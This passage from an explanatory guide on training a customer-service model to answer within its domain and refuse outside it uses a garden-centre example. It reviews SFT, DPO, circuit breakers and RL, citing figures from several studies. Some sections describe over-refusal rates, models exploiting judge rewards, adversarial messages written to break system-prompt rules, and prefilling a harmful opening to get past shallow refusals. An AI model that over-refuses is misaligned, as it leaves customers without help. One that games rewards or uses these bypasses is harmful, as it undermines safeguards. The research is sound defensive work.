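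The trained 43B models look almost perfect on synthetic distractors, but the one trained on GPT-4's data missed a quarter of the human-written ones. Sreedhar and colleagues found that two-thirds of the synthetic distractors left the permitted subject, compared with a third of the human ones. The human distractors were also closer in meaning to the message before them. In a conversation about closing a bank account, the synthetic distractor was a question about trends in digital payments, while the human one was about how many transactions were pending.

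A customer who wants to close an account may well need to know about pending transactions, so some of the gap may come from disputable labels. The human test is also small and covers only banking. Still, a deployer that tests only on distractors from the teacher model will probably overestimate how well its own model refuses.

Of the two 43B models, the one that refused more off-topic messages also refused more proper questions. Suppose the garden centre receives 950 in-domain messages and 50 off-topic ones in a week, and the models refuse at the same rates as in the human test. The model trained on GPT-4's data would decline about 37 of the off-topic messages and 5 of the proper questions. The model trained on Mixtral's data would decline about 47 and 31. Stopping ten more off-topic requests would mean refusing 26 more proper questions, which isn't worth it if the ten are requests for recipes.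 One cause may be that Mixtral often wrote on-topic questions as distractors. The researchers filtered these out with another model, but some probably remained and taught the model to refuse proper questions.

In a separate test on 20 conversations, the untrained 43B model went along with 22% of distractors in the first turn and 86% in the ninth. The trained model never went along with more than 2%. The garden centre should therefore put some of its refusal examples late in long conversations.

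### Questions that a document seems to answer

A customer can stay within the domain and still ask something that the documents don't answer. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) generated such questions from 2,000 news articles and called these questions out-of-scope, meaning outside the document, not outside the domain.

First, a language model lists the main facts in an article. The researchers then hide a third of the facts and have the model guess what is missing, without showing it the article. They do the same for the other thirds and repeat the cycle several times, so invented facts gradually replace the real ones. The model then discards any invented fact that the article supports, turns each remaining one into a question, and removes questions that the article can answer. Given a care sheet on fuchsias, the model might invent a weekly dose of tomato feed and produce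 the question "How much tomato feed does my fuchsia need each week?", which sounds like something the sheet must cover.

The dataset has about 10,200 unanswerable questions and 9,100 answerable ones. People checked 216 of the questions and found that 94.9% had the right label. For about half of the unanswerable questions, the top search result was the article the question came from, so an assistant with retrieval would often receive a page that looks right but lacks the answer.

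Peng and colleagues gave several models an article and a question the article did not answer, and counted how often each model pointed out that the answer was missing.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the document | 13.9% | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| The same, with two worked examples | 62.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Reason step by step, and state if the document can't answer | 61.1% | 77.5% | 92.0% |

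The researchers attribute the largest model's gain with the last prompt to its reasoning ability. But that prompt, unlike the plain one, also told the models to state when a question has no answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. These models are old, and newer ones may do better without help. The instruction is only one sentence, though, so the garden centre should include it anyway.

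Peng and colleagues also trained a probe to detect unanswerable questions from a model's internal activations. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B was about as accurate as asking Llama 3.1 70B directly. The small model's activations therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that its replies did not reliably reflect. Training examples in which the page lacks the answer may help the model use that information.

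### Obvious refusals and matched pairs

Suppose the garden centre trains its assistant on 100 plant questions with answers and 100 refusals of requests for code, recipes and football scores (again, the numbers are illustrative). The intended rule is to refuse whatever the garden centre doesn't do. But all 200 examples also fit a much simpler rule, which is to refuse any message that doesn't mention plants or orders. Training on them doesn't favour the intended rule, and a model that learns the simpler one will answer the question about the cracked wall because it mentions a tree.

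Adding only near misses that get refused can make the model refuse on-topic requests too. If every training message about a neighbour and a wall gets a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any message with those words, including one from a customer who wants to prune the ivy on a neighbour's wall.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured this effect with harmful requests. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything and trained it on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. When the harmless requests were about 22,000 general instructions, the trained model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. They then replaced the general instructions with 248 requests made from the harmful ones by removing only the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents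 became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. Refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%. The matched examples also made the model somewhat less strict, as the share of harmful requests that got past its refusals rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8% on three test sets.

Sun and colleagues used pairs to train models that check booking assistants. They copied each conversation that broke a rule and changed only the assistant's last message so that it complied. In unfamiliar situations, their largest model was right in 93–96% of cases when the training data included these copies and 57–66% when it didn't. Part of this gain arose because the test also contained altered copies. But the copies are hard to judge without training. Given the rules and a few examples, GPT-4 correctly passed 99% of ordinary acceptable conversations but only 64% of the altered ones.

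Neither experiment tested scope refusals, but the same reasoning applies to them. A good pair keeps the setting and changes what the customer wants. For example, "My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How much does he owe me?" could be paired with "My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How do I stop them spreading?" Both mention the neighbour, the roots and the wall, so the model can only tell them apart by what the customer is asking for.

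*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which predates chat models, found that adding more off-topic training examples tended to help, but that they were expensive and difficult to produce.

### How to word a refusal

A fixed refusal sentence is practical because a manager can approve it once and a tester can count refusals by searching for it, as Sreedhar and colleagues did. However, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock openings make over-refusal worse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. They tested the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

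| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal first, then the reason | 39% |
| Reason first, stock refusal last | 60% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% |

The model complied with 2–6% of harmful requests in all four cases. Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening teaches the model to link the opening to superficial features of a request, whereas a specific reason depends on what the request means. A scope refusal without a refusal sentence could leave the customer waiting for an answer, so the garden centre might compromise by giving the specific reason first: "What your neighbour owes you is a legal question, so I can't advise on it here."

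The stated reason for a refusal should also be true. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals by whether the model gives no reason, claims that it lacks the ability, cites its own rules or objects on ethical grounds. A claim of inability such as "I don't know how to write code" would be false for a model that has only learned to decline coding requests, and it would mislead both customers and the staff who read the logs. "I'm only set up to help with plants and orders" is accurate. In a similar case from Anthropic's guidance, an airline instructs its assistant not to discuss the weather. If a customer brings it up, the assistant should say that it can't discuss that topic.

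After stating the limit, the assistant can offer an alternative. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that could be harmless or malicious. Flat refusals did worst, and refusals with an explanation or an alternative did better. Vague, general replies that never mentioned refusing did best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. This style is a poor fit for scoping, because a vague reply about the cracked wall would still be legal advice, and the customer wouldn't learn that they need to ask someone else.

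Good wording can't make up for refusing too often. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people an AI system's replies to 18 questions. When the system declined two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. The reasons included a lack of relevant information. When the system declined four, giving a reason made no significant difference. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. A garden centre that judged its assistant by customer ratings alone would therefore favour invented answers over admissions that the answer isn't in the care sheet.

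The conversation should be able to continue after a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which studies emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that repeating a refusal word for word leads to a dead end where users escalate or leave. Sreedhar and colleagues tried replacing their fixed sentence with replies that steer the user back. When a customer arranging a transfer asks how banks choose security questions, the bot says the questions are there to protect the customer and returns to resetting the password. This sounds natural but never tells the customer that the bot won't answer. A refusal can say so and still steer the user back, and some training conversations should continue with an ordinary plant question that gets an ordinary answer.

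### Sample training items

| Customer's message | Reply in the training set | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How do I stop them spreading? | A root barrier, a rigid sheet sunk into a trench between the tree and the wall, can help. Ask a tree surgeon before you cut any large roots, because the tree may become unstable. | In the domain; pair with the next item |
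| My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How much does he owe me? | What he owes you is a legal question, and I'm only set up to help with plants and orders. Your insurer may be able to advise you. I can help you stop the roots spreading. | Near miss |
| Write a Python script that sorts a list of names. | Coding isn't something I help with here, but I can answer questions about plants, products, orders and opening hours. | Unrelated |
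| (After the Python refusal) OK, why are my tomato leaves curling? | Hot, dry weather and uneven watering are common causes. Keep the compost evenly moist and check under the leaves for greenfly. | Return to the topic |
| Will this clematis survive on my windy roof terrace? | Our page on this clematis doesn't mention exposed sites. Shall I pass your question to our plant team? | Not in the documents |
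| How can I kill my neighbour's hedge without him noticing? | I won't help damage someone else's hedge. If it's growing into your garden, I can explain how to trim your side without harming it. | Harmful |
| My child has just eaten foxglove. What do I do? | Call the emergency services or a poison centre now, even if your child seems well. Keep a piece of the plant to show them. | Safety exception; fixed text |
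| Is foxglove safe to grow where my toddler plays? | No, every part of it is poisonous. Snapdragons have similar tall spikes of flowers and are a safer choice. | In the domain; pair with the emergency |

A teacher model can turn each item into dozens of variants, with misspellings, different customers and different points in a conversation. For the emergency item, it should vary what the customer says but keep the approved reply unchanged. The garden centre's staff are least needed for the unrelated requests, which a teacher model writes well. Their time is better spent on the near misses, because they answer customers every day and know which questions sound like the shop's business but aren't.

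## Training the model to answer in the domain and refuse outside it

The garden centre now has two kinds of training example: plant questions with answers, and off-topic requests with refusals. It can train a model on them in several ways, or skip training and rely on a written instruction. Most of the evidence on how these options compare comes from a study by Yunis and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used three now-old models with 7–8 billion weights, so their ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact figures.

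### A system prompt alone

The cheapest method is to put instructions in the prompt, which needs no training examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The garden centre's prompt should also include the approved text for emergencies.

In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B to accept only maths and programming tasks. The model refused only 28% of unrelated requests, and also refused 16% of the requests it should have answered. When prompted to stay within permitted subjects, the old models in *Steering to Say No* refused between 0 and 28.5% of questions outside them.

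Newer models respond better, especially with a reminder. *OffTopicEval* tested "prompt grounding", which points the model back to its system prompt, and found that it raised refusals of off-topic requests by 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 27% for Qwen3 30B. A reminder adds a few tokens to each message, so the garden centre should measure its effect before paying for any training.

The prompt is also worth keeping afterwards. Yunis and colleagues used it in training and testing for every other method, so their figures for those methods reflect the method and the prompt together.

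### Supervised fine-tuning on answers and refusals

In SFT, the input is a list of requests, each with one wanted reply. For a request q and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the wanted reply. If the model starts its reply to the Python request with the first token of the refusal 5% of the time, that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if it does so 90% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

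For scoping, Yunis and colleagues add up two such losses:

L_scope = L_gen + λ · L_rej

L_gen is the loss on replies to accepted requests, and L_rej is the loss on refusals. With λ set to 1, the two have equal weight. A deployer more concerned with stopping off-topic requests could raise λ, but the model might then refuse more requests it should answer. Training computes the loss only on the replies, so that the model does not overfit to the wording of a small set of requests, and it updates only a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

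Every refusal in their data is the same sentence, "I cannot answer that." Stock refusals can make over-refusal worse, as the previous section explained. Kim and Kim also tried 15 different phrasings, from formal to empathetic, while keeping the reason for each refusal the same. With these varied phrasings, the model answered more of the harmless questions than with one fixed sentence, but fewer than when the training replies gave only the reason.

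SFT can also teach the model to write down its decision before it replies. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to write out which permissions a request needs and whether the user has them, and then to answer or refuse. Training uses the ordinary loss on the decision and the reply together. The garden centre's assistant could write a hidden line such as "Topic: legal liability. In the domain: no." This would add tokens to every message, but staff could read the line in the logs to see why the assistant refused a customer's request.

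### Direct preference optimisation

SFT shows the model only good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it a preferred reply and a rejected one for each request. For the question about the cracked wall, the preferred reply would be the scope refusal and the rejected one a confident estimate of the damages. For a question about stopping the roots, the preferred reply would be the advice and the rejected one a refusal. Pairs of this second kind can train the model directly against over-refusal.

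The method compares the model with a frozen copy from before DPO, called the reference. Write π(w) for the probability that the model gives to the preferred reply, π(l) for the rejected reply, and π_ref for the reference's probabilities. The loss, as *ToolRLA* (2026) sets it out, is

Δ = ln [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − ln [π(l) / π_ref(l)]

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For the Python request, the refusal is preferred and the script is rejected. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so Δ is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the refusal is four times as likely as it was and the script a quarter as likely, then Δ = ln 4 − ln ¼ = 2.77. With β at 0.5, σ(1.39) is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. With β at 0.1, σ(0.28) is 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. Training therefore keeps pushing the model away from the reference for longer when β is small.

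The loss also determines how much each pair changes the model's parameters. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) shows that DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose margin is still too small. In the example with β at 0.5, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, ignoring a constant factor, so training shifts toward requests that the model still gets wrong.

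But the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies have changed relative to each other. It would also be 0.22 if the refusal had become half as likely and the script 1/32 as likely. The lost probability would then have gone to other replies, which may be no better than the script. A deployer should read what the model writes after DPO and not rely on the falling loss.

The choice of rejected replies also affects how well DPO works. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used DPO on medical multiple-choice questions, with randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected replies. DPO scored 8 and 14 points below SFT on two models, and 7 points above it on a third, which had the least knowledge before training. The paper's explanation is that a model learns little from a random wrong answer it can already rule out. For the garden centre, the most useful rejected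 replies are probably the mistakes its assistant makes.

*ToolRLA* shows how to correct excessive refusal, a common side effect of training a model to refuse. Two compliance officers compared replies from an agent for financial questions to produce 2,038 preference pairs. After DPO, the agent refused 8% of requests it should have answered. The developers added about 300 pairs that preferred a helpful reply to an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, which cut the rate to 1.5%. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one helped more.

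### Circuit breakers

SFT and DPO train on what the model writes. Circuit breakers, a method first designed to stop harmful output, train on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while it processes text. The input is a set of accepted requests and a set of rejected ones. The loss has two terms and doesn't contain a refusal sentence. Write a for the activations of the original model at certain layers and a′ for those of the model in training:

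L_keep = ‖a − a′‖² on accepted requests

L_turn = max(0, cos(a, a′)) on rejected requests

The first term is the squared distance between the old and new activations, so it is 0 only if they are identical. If a layer had only two numbers, and a plant question changed them from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the term would be 1. The second term is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, with negative values set to 0. For the Python request, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives 0.96, because the direction is almost the same. Moving to (4, −3) gives 0, because the old and new activations are at right angles, and turning them further would not lower the term. The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

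The keep term is essential. *Steering to Say No* uses a different method that also shifts activations towards refusal, and reports that removing the parts of its loss that protect permitted questions raised refusals of those questions from 0.5% to 97%.

When the activations are at right angles to their usual direction, the model can no longer produce a sensible reply. Asked to write a letter to a younger self, one model in the experiments by Yunis and colleagues repeatedly produced "words words TV, words TV". A shop can't show that to a customer, so the software around the model has to detect broken text and replace it with a proper refusal. If the garden centre had left emergencies out of the accepted set, a customer whose child had eaten foxglove would get the same gibberish.

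A deployer can also run SFT first, to improve the answers and teach the refusal sentence, and then use circuit breakers to block the kinds of request that SFT missed.

### How Yunis and colleagues compared the methods

The researchers took their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with instructions and reference answers, and added two other datasets. They grouped the requests into ten categories:

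- judging sentiment, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing text, composing stories, continuing dialogues and working out the result of a described function;
- answering factual questions, solving simple maths problems and handling general requests, such as one for a lunch recipe.

They used the second group mainly for testing. Unless they state otherwise, each training run had 2,048 accepted and 2,048 rejected prompts, with each set divided evenly among its categories. They tested on 256 new prompts per category and counted refusals separately for accepted prompts, off-topic categories that appeared in training, and off-topic categories that did not. The models were Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

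They scored the accepted tasks by accuracy for sentiment and toxicity, and by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, for most of the rest. They describe this as a rough proxy. ROUGE-L also favours SFT, because SFT learns the style of the reference answers.

They detected refusals by searching the first 30 characters of each reply for nine expressions, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "don't". For circuit breakers they also counted repeated strings of text. On 90 sample replies, the repetition check missed one refusal and raised no false alarms. A Llama model with 70 billion weights did much worse as a judge. The keyword search works because the training data has only one refusal sentence. It would count "You don't need to feed lavender" as a refusal and would miss "What he owes you is a legal question". A garden centre that follows the previous section's advice on wording therefore needs a different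 detector.

### Results with several accepted tasks

A real assistant does more than one thing, so the most informative experiment is the one that gave Mistral 7B several accepted categories. In the first setting, the model was trained to accept six kinds of classification and writing and to refuse maths and programming. In the second, it was trained to accept maths and programming and to refuse the other six. The table gives the first setting, then the second.

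| Method | Task score (0–1) | Accepted requests refused | Off-topic requests refused, kinds seen in training | Off-topic requests refused, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 / 0.15 | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| SFT | 0.46 / 0.26 | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| DPO | 0.21 / 0.23 | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 / 0.14 | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
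| SFT, then circuit breakers | 0.46 / 0.27 | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |

(A probe, which a later section covers, refused 91% and 93% of the unseen kinds.)

Every trained model refuses almost all requests of the kinds it trained on. The models differ on unseen kinds of request, shown in the last column, which matter most for scoping. In the first setting, the SFT model refused only 28% of these requests, fewer than were refused with the system prompt alone. Its training included refusals of sums and programs, and it seems to have learned to refuse little else.

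SFT gave much better answers, though. Circuit breakers keep the activations on accepted requests close to the original model's, so their task score and over-refusal rate are almost the same as the system prompt's. DPO had the lowest task score in the first setting. In its training pairs, the rejected reply to every request the model should accept was a refusal, which teaches the model to answer these requests without teaching it how to answer them well.

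The garden centre's illustrative week has 950 proper questions and 50 off-topic ones, all of unseen kinds. At the first setting's rates, SFT would decline 14 off-topic requests and about 10 proper questions, and DPO would decline 27 and 10. Circuit breakers would decline about 40 off-topic requests, but also 95 proper questions. They would decline this many because Mistral handles the system prompt poorly, and a newer model would probably turn away fewer customers.

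The figures for unseen kinds are not very reliable. In these two settings, eight of the ten categories appear in training, so the average covers only factual questions and general requests. The average also varies widely, with a margin of 23 points either way on the 79% for circuit breakers. The categories are also types of task, which the instruction usually makes clear, whereas a garden centre's domain is a subject, and subjects overlap.

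### Varied refusals matter more than many refusals

SFT did much better on unseen requests in the second setting (52%) than in the first (28%). It trained on refusals from six categories in the second setting and only two in the first. The accepted tasks also differed, so this comparison alone proves little. In a cleaner test, Yunis and colleagues accepted only sentiment analysis and varied the number of categories in the refusal set from one to four. The total stayed at 2,048 examples, so each added category left fewer examples of the others.

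On all three models, circuit breakers did relatively better than SFT when the refusals came from few categories, and SFT was much stronger when the same number of refusals covered more categories. If every refusal involves a summary, the model can lower the loss by simply refusing summaries. Circuit breakers depend less on variety and sometimes did worse with more of it, perhaps because it is harder to redirect many kinds of activation at once.

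If the garden centre uses 600 refusal examples (an illustrative number), it should therefore take ten from each of 60 subjects rather than 200 each on code, recipes and football. A teacher model can write these in an hour, so SFT's main weakness is easy to fix. Yunis and colleagues recommend SFT or a probe as the default unless the refusal data lacks variety. Near misses still need the matched pairs described in the previous section, because a wide range of subjects doesn't by itself show the model where the domain ends.

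### Small datasets, narrow domains and unstable training

Most methods worked well with very little data, in some cases 128 examples. For sentiment analysis, more prompts barely changed the results. DPO was the main exception and generally improved as the data grew, while the results for circuit breakers varied without a clear pattern.

*Steering to Say No* reports less encouraging results for small datasets. LoRA adapters trained on 200 questions inside the permitted subjects and 200 outside them refused between 7.5% and 100% of outside questions, depending on the model and subject. One adapter that refused 98% of outside questions also refused 46.5% of permitted questions about art theory. Sentiment analysis is an unusually easy domain to recognise, which may explain why 128 examples were enough. The garden centre should treat a few hundred examples as a first attempt and test whether it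 needs more.

Yunis and colleagues tested how narrow a domain can be by having models accept one task from a category, such as summarising news, and refuse the others. When the refusal set included those other tasks, every method except the system prompt did well. When it didn't, circuit breakers still did well, alone or after SFT. But when the refusal set contained only other kinds of summary, circuit breakers failed badly on unrelated requests, while DPO did quite well. So circuit breakers are not always the safer choice when the refusal data is uniform. A shop that sells only roses would gain more from adding refusal examples about orchids and tomatoes than from changing methods.

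Among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the larger ones were generally easier to scope. The comparison stopped at 8 billion, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models. A higher LoRA rank also helped DPO, but circuit breakers worked best at a middling rank.

Circuit breakers were by far the hardest method to tune. The best layers to target differed between models, and on Granite a small change in the number of training steps could change performance drastically. The researchers chose most settings using a single combination of accepted and rejected tasks and then reused them, which may have put such a sensitive method at a disadvantage. DPO had an extra setting to tune, β, with five values to search. A small business without a machine-learning team would struggle to tune a method whose results can change from one run to the next.

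### Reinforcement learning and newer models

Since 2025, many developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Most of this work trains models to follow system prompts under pressure or to say that they can't answer. Little of it deals with scope refusals, but the lessons apply to them too.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Wnuan* (2026), which describes a model for questions about a company's internal knowledge, starts with SFT and then uses GRPO with five replies per prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the garden centre's model writes five replies to the question about the cracked wall, and only one is a scope refusal. It gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average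 is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so training makes the refusal more likely because its advantage is (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, while each of the others has an advantage of −0.5.

If none of the five is a refusal, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) ran into this problem with models that had a 0% refusal rate on maths problems they couldn't solve. Sampling a refusal would have taken far too many attempts, so the researchers added one to the training batch for every failed attempt. For scoping, SFT can solve the same problem by teaching the model to refuse some of the time before reinforcement learning starts.

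The reward in *Knowing When to Quit* is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This wouldn't work for scoping, because it would reward the model for writing a correct Python script when it should refuse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) has separate rewards for questions that the model should answer and questions that it shouldn't, and a scoping project needs the same split. The project also needs to keep the model from refusing too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing when a batch contains too many refusals and raises it when there are too few.

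In *IH-Challenge*, the most relevant study of a recent commercial model, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. Each task has a simple rule in the system prompt, such as replying only in a certain format or never revealing a PIN. A second model writes messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tries them out and revises them. A short program checks the final reply and gives the reward. To discourage the model from refusing everything, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

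The share of replies that kept to the rules rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks as they went. The share of harmless requests handled correctly rose from 79% to 100% on the researchers' own test of over-refusal but fell from 91% to 90% on another test, so that improvement may not extend far beyond the training tasks. The trained model was as good as before at science and maths. It did somewhat worse in ordinary chat, which is what a customer service bot is judged on, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

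A domain restriction is also a rule in a system prompt that users try to get around, so similar training should help, but the reward can be harder to compute. A program can check whether a reply contains a PIN, and perhaps whether it contains Python code, but checking whether it amounts to legal advice takes a judge model. Guo and colleagues avoided tasks that need a judge model because models in training learn to exploit its mistakes.

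Other recent work suggests that reinforcement learning is most useful near the boundary of a domain. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained small models to refuse when the retrieved documents lack the answer, and correct refusals improved by 43.3%. *Learning to Refuse*, which concerns finding moments in a video from a description, uses GRPO to handle descriptions that nearly match the video, because earlier methods could reject only unrelated ones.

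Reinforcement learning may add little to refusals that SFT already teaches well. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model scored 42.5 for handling adversarial requests before training, 73.5 after SFT and 74.7 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also fail outright. In the medical experiments of *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, GRPO on a 7-billion-weight model collapsed within 500 steps at every setting tried. The researchers attribute this to the way their single-GPU setup computed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and a small firm might well use a similar setup.

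A different approach is to train one refusal adapter for each ability that the deployer wants to block. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) did this for abilities such as maths and database queries, so that a provider could sell them as extras. During training, the researchers looked for the small disturbance to the activations that made the model most likely to answer, and trained it to refuse despite that disturbance. A second term in the loss kept its replies to general questions close to the original model's. The adapters refused every request for a blocked ability and reduced performance elsewhere by at most 7%. But when the researchers added several adapters together, the model replied "Sorry, sorry" to everything, so they had to limit the strength of the combined adapter in each layer. The method also needs a list of abilities to block, and a business such as a garden centre can't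 list everything outside its domain.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The model is rented and the deployer can't train it | System prompt with a reminder, plus outside checks | Refusals of proper questions |
| The deployer can train the model and generate varied refusals | SFT, with the system prompt kept in place | Unseen kinds of off-topic request |
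| After SFT, the same mistakes keep coming back | DPO on pairs built from those mistakes | Over-refusal and poorer answers |
| Refusal examples cover only a few subjects, and the deployer can't get more | Circuit breakers, after SFT if answer quality matters | Broken text and unstable training |
| Users actively try to break the rules, and a program can check the replies | Reinforcement learning after SFT | Poorer ordinary chat and exploited rewards |

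The garden centre can use the prompt alone (the first row) if it does well enough on the test of 100 questions from the domain and 100 from outside it. Otherwise SFT is the natural next step, because it uses data the shop already has, gives the best answers and is the easiest training method to get right. The off-topic half of the test should include subjects that are not in the refusal examples. Without them, SFT would have looked nearly perfect in both experiments in the results table.

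The test should score the answers too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a customer support agent to answer, ask for clarification, hand over to a person or end the conversation, and reports how often the outcome met the customer's need. A shop could measure this too.

No choice in the table gives a complete defence. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning and a form of preference training on three models, using refusals of harmful requests. None of the methods produced refusals that were at once hard to disable, harmless to general ability and correctable with small edits. If a wrong answer to an off-topic request would only waste a few of the garden centre's tokens, SFT is enough. If it could hurt someone, the garden centre also needs a check outside the model.

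## What refusal training changes inside the model

SFT can teach the garden centre's assistant to refuse a Python request while barely changing what the model learned about Python in pretraining. Researchers study this by comparing a model's activations before and after training, and by altering the activations or the training data to see how the refusals change. Most study refusals of harmful requests, so applying their results to scope refusals takes some inference.

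### Where the activations change

Yunis and colleagues ran the same prompts through Mistral 7B before and after scoping. For each token and layer, they measured the cosine distance between the old and new activations, which is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. They then averaged the distances by position, counting back from the end of the prompt.

SFT and DPO changed the activations only at the last few positions of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. This difference was clearest for the kinds of off-topic request in the training data. On unseen kinds, circuit breakers had a much weaker effect, and SFT and DPO made only small changes in the deeper layers, near the end of the prompt.

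This fits the training losses, since only the circuit-breaker loss acts directly on the activations. SFT and DPO only have to change the reply, and changing the activations just before it begins is enough. The SFT model therefore processes most of "Write a Python script that sorts a list of names" as the general model would, and differs only when it is about to answer.

Yunis and colleagues suggest that SFT and DPO leave "cracks" for attackers to exploit, and that this may be why circuit breakers resist attacks better. But their evidence is only correlational, because they didn't vary how far the change to the model extended while keeping the rest of the method the same.

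### The first few tokens of a reply

Researchers had already found something similar in the replies of safety-trained models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no safety training. At each position in a set of harmful replies, they measured how much the two versions' predictions of the next token differed, using the KL divergence

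D = Σᵥ p(v) · ln [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to token v. If the trained model gives 90% to "I" and 10% to "Sure", and the base model does the reverse, D is 1.76. If they agree, D is 0. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Refusal training can work by changing only the start of a reply, because a model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Suppose, for illustration, that the general model starts a script in 90% of its replies to the Python request and finishes 95% of the scripts it starts. It then produces a complete script about 86% of the time. If training cuts the 90% to 1% and leaves the 95% unchanged, the model produces a complete script less than 1% of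 the time, even though it can still finish nearly every script it starts.

A refusal at the start of the reply was enough to make the base models look safe. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful tokens that training would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that SFT and DPO have little effect on later tokens when the base model reliably continues a reply the way it began.

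### Does a shallow change make a weak refusal?

To test the link, Qi and colleagues extended refusal training past the start of the reply. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They then started both models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. With five tokens, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With 40, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also did better against attacks that were not in its training data, and was almost as good at ordinary requests.

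This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the training and saw the refusals get stronger. The retrained model also saw more ordinary refusals, so this isn't a perfect test of depth. The garden centre could do the same by training on a few replies that start a script, then stop and explain that the assistant doesn't help with coding.

A second experiment showed how much refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty for moving token probabilities away from the original model's, applied mainly to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

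*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that training on examples in a particular order made harmful tokens less likely deep into a reply. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop in their log probability grew from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models' refusals also became harder to bypass. But the new order may have changed other things too, so the larger drop may not be why the refusals became stronger.

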